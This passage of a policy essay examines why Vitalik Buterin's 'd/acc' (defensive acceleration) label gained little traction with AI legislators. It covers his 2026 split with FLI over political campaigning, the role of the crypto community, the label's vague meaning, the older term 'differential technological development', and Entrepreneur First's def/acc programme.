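On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote that his gift did not mean he agreed with what FLI was doing. FLI had shown him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work on peace and on helping people find out what is true, but it had since made cultural and political action its main method. Buterin said FLI's reason was that AI was advancing quickly and somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbying budgets. He worried that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" could cause a backlash and lead to authoritarian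 and fragile solutions, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

For example, he said FLI's main approach in biology was to put safeguards into AI models and machines that make biological material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can get around such safeguards. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his fear that the strategy leads first to "let's ban open-source AI" and then to support for one trusted company to dominate the world. Malwa reports that he also repeated his complaint about exemptions for national security agencies.

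Buterin still praised FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power, and its Pro-Human AI Declaration for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and their disagreement is good evidence that this is true.

His alternative was to fund defensive tools, including the secure hardware and software he had sold ether to support. This choice matters more to d/acc's fortunes than FTX does, because he was the only person who could easily have paid for a d/acc lobby, and he distrusts lobbies.

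### Invitations and tickets

Requiring a conference ticket probably kept most legislators' advisers out of the audience in Bangkok and Buenos Aires. But it doesn't explain why so few AI policy people spoke there, since organisers invite their speakers and had found pandemic researchers with no connection to Ethereum. AI safety was rare even in the three cities where no ticket was needed.

Some people in AI policy also learned about d/acc without an event. Jaan Tallinn, who read Buterin's essay in draft, is one of the five directors of FLI, one of the best-funded AI policy organisations, and takes part in its decisions. FLI nevertheless chose "pro-human" for its own campaign.

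Venues probably also mattered because FLI goes to the people it wants to influence. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) describes occasional events and direct meetings with members of the Bundestag. FLI reported spending nothing on lobbying in Germany in 2025, so this need not be expensive. Its one specific request there is for Germany to start negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

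D/acc's supporters mostly invited people to join them, which would give a legislator, such as a Bundestag member, little to act on. In November 2025 the privacy project human.tech, which the Holonym Foundation runs, helped bring 25 "builders, artists, scientists, and activists" to Edge City Patagonia for ten days. They produced eleven submissions, including films, open hardware and governance frameworks. Human.tech's *What is d/acc* (2026) lets readers who want to take part sign a declaration and have their commitment recorded on a blockchain.

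### What officials could have done with it

For thirteen months after his first d/acc essay, Buterin proposed no rule that a legislator could adopt. In that time the EU's AI Act came into force and California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB-1047. Buterin's proposals on liability and the soft pause came in January 2025, after both debates had ended. This timing is the best reason to think that d/acc's content, rather than its crypto base, held the label back.

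If so, interest should have grown once the proposals existed. It did among AI forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Alexander, but not among legislators. No single parliament could enact the soft pause. Liability would have been much easier to turn into a bill, but Buterin presented it in an essay that also covered air filters, prediction markets and open-source software funding.

FLI's *Our work* page, by contrast, lists recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan. It says these would protect "the presidency from AI loss-of-control" and American workers from replacement. Buterin might dislike both the phrasing and the politics, but an official could see at once whom the document was for.

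*Technological Metamodernism*, a serialised book in dialogue form, identifies a difficulty with d/acc that better drafting would not remove. One speaker, Hilma, admires d/acc and explains that it treats AI as one technology among many, whereas e/acc and its pessimistic opponents both treat AI as the turning point in history. That is a good reason for a vaccine researcher to like d/acc, but it also means that most of d/acc is irrelevant to someone writing AI rules.

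Hilma also doubts that the world can coordinate as d/acc requires. Even Ethereum, whose members already believe in decentralisation, has to work constantly to stop power collecting in a few hands. Elsewhere, profits favour weapons and large centralised systems, and social pressure is weak by comparison. She concludes that d/acc risks working only among "true believers in small communities". This is the most serious argument that the crypto base misled d/acc's supporters. They had seen voluntary persuasion succeed in cases such as the shift away from Prysm, and may have underestimated how unusual the conditions were.

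The base also affected which parts of d/acc outsiders heard about. Wiblin complained to Buterin in 2024 that a host of Bankless had described effective altruism as anti-technology. In January 2026 human.tech presented d/acc as a third option between acceleration and a pause, and associated the pause with "a rationalist remaking of society". It argued that power ends up with "whoever moves fastest or regulates hardest". It did not mention that Buterin had proposed a pause of his own a year earlier. An AI safety researcher or regulator who met d/acc this way would probably have concluded that its supporters saw them as part of the problem.

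The explanations based on crypto and on content overlap here. Even if no one was thinking about FTX, d/acc may have lost some policy allies because crypto groups spread only the half of it that matched what they already believed.

### A confusing word with older rivals

Newcomers to "d/acc" have to ask what the "d" stands for, and supporters give different answers. Buterin gave it four meanings. At human.tech, it stands for "defensive, decentralized, or differential", and democracy appears further down in the explanation. The "or" matters because a defensive technology can be highly centralised, and a decentralised one can help attackers. Hilma calls the result a Rorschach test in which people see the technologies they prefer.

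The "accelerationism" in the name also causes trouble. In the same dialogue, the character who stands for the reader has just agreed that e/acc was a problem, and responds to d/acc by asking whether it is "yet another variant of accelerationism". The exchange is invented, but an official could easily react the same way. Buterin chose the suffix to address e/acc supporters in their own language, which suited a reply to Andreessen better than it suits government officials.

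Confusion does not seem to have been the main obstacle, though, since d/acc did not struggle everywhere. Vagueness seems to have helped at first, when Andreessen and people who fear extinction from AI could both recommend the essay. Legislation needs definitions, but a minister can praise defensive acceleration in a speech without deciding whether it includes nuclear power stations.

Policy people also had other terms for much of the same idea. Bostrom's "differential technological development" was 21 years old when Buterin published his essay, and human.tech itself credits Bostrom. *Technological Metamodernism* describes how Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford developed the idea by distinguishing three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

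- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons.
- Defensive technologies protect people and leave the danger itself unchanged, as vaccines do.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as renewable energy does in place of fossil fuels.

D/acc is mainly about defensive technologies, with some interest in substitutes, but governments can most easily require safety technologies. For example, a law can oblige companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This is close to the approach that Buterin called fragile when he criticised FLI. Officials therefore had a reason beyond habit to prefer the older vocabulary, which covered the measures they can impose. This is an inference, since nobody in government has given that reason.

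The older terms do not cover everything, however. Hilma points out that a world government with perfect surveillance could practise differential development, and Buterin's contribution was to rule that out. If existing vocabulary were all that held his label back, policy writers who care about spreading power should have adopted it. Naam cares a great deal about spreading power, but he coined "plural AI" instead. Writers like to name their own ideas, and they need an extra reason to use a term from someone else's blog.

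### One person's project

The label's appearances closely follow Buterin's schedule. Events that other people held under the name stayed small, and their proposal for a d/acc hub failed. This fits the view that too much depended on him, and nothing in the record fits the FTX explanation as well.

Dependence on a single donor does not fully explain it, because FLI also depends on one. A single source provided 99 percent of FLI's revenue in 2025, and that money came originally from the same man. But FLI has paid staff who do the work whether or not the donor is interested, which d/acc apparently lacks. FLI's 2024 tax filing lists a director of policy and a director of US policy among its best-paid employees.

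Buterin's own interventions do little to fill the gap. When Anthropic was in dispute with the White House over the military use of its AI, he told the company, "Do not back down." DL News reported his support under the headline *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House clash*. He could say this, and journalists could report it, without a philosophy. Each time he comments on AI as a famous programmer, his opinion gets attention but the label gets little of it. A movement with other spokespeople could have linked his opinions to the label.

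### Def/acc as a comparison

Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme is the closest thing to d/acc without crypto. If the crypto connection was what put governments off, def/acc should have been much better received by them, but it had no clearer effect on AI legislation than Buterin's d/acc did.

The comparison is rough because Entrepreneur First changed several things at once. It dropped decentralization and democracy from the definition, which also made def/acc easier to explain. It had better contacts in government than Buterin's helpers, and it never asked for a law, so the absence of one is not a failure. If def/acc had spread widely in Whitehall, it would have been impossible to tell whether the cause was the absence of crypto, the simpler definition or Clifford's contacts.

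Clifford kept the "acc" suffix, so it did not put off everyone close to government. Removing crypto was not enough to turn the idea into AI policy, which makes it harder to blame crypto for most of the gap between the two.

### What the label would have lacked without crypto

The history of the older term "differential technological development" supports the view that the crypto base helped d/acc. For two decades only philosophers and policy researchers used it, mostly in papers. D/acc had its own events within a year because the Ethereum community provided venues, an audience and a habit of attending. Human.tech concluded from its own residency that "when aligned builders share a philosophical anchor, philosophy becomes practice". It was promoting its own event, and eleven submissions in ten days is a modest result, but policy researchers seldom get that far with a concept.

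The crypto base contributed most in hardware. Its engineers had a commercial reason to work on secure chips, and an AI policy institute would have had trouble attracting them. Without crypto, the Buenos Aires morning on trusted hardware would not have happened in a similar form.

The argument is weaker for biology. Buterin already knew health researchers through Balvi and could have brought them together under any name. His personal fortune and contacts brought them in, and although these came from crypto, they did not depend on the Ethereum community's enthusiasm. His money is therefore not evidence of the community's role in the way its conferences are.

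Another organisation might also have adopted d/acc. Entrepreneur First took up a variant, and the Foresight Institute, which had a speaker at the Berkeley day, received a grant from FLI in 2025 for its work on hopeful visions of the future. FLI had money, offices in Brussels and Washington, and a director who had read the draft. If it had adopted d/acc in 2023, legislators would almost certainly know the label better today. But FLI would have used it to campaign for the kind of rules that Buterin has since criticised, and he would probably have come to object to FLI's use of his term.
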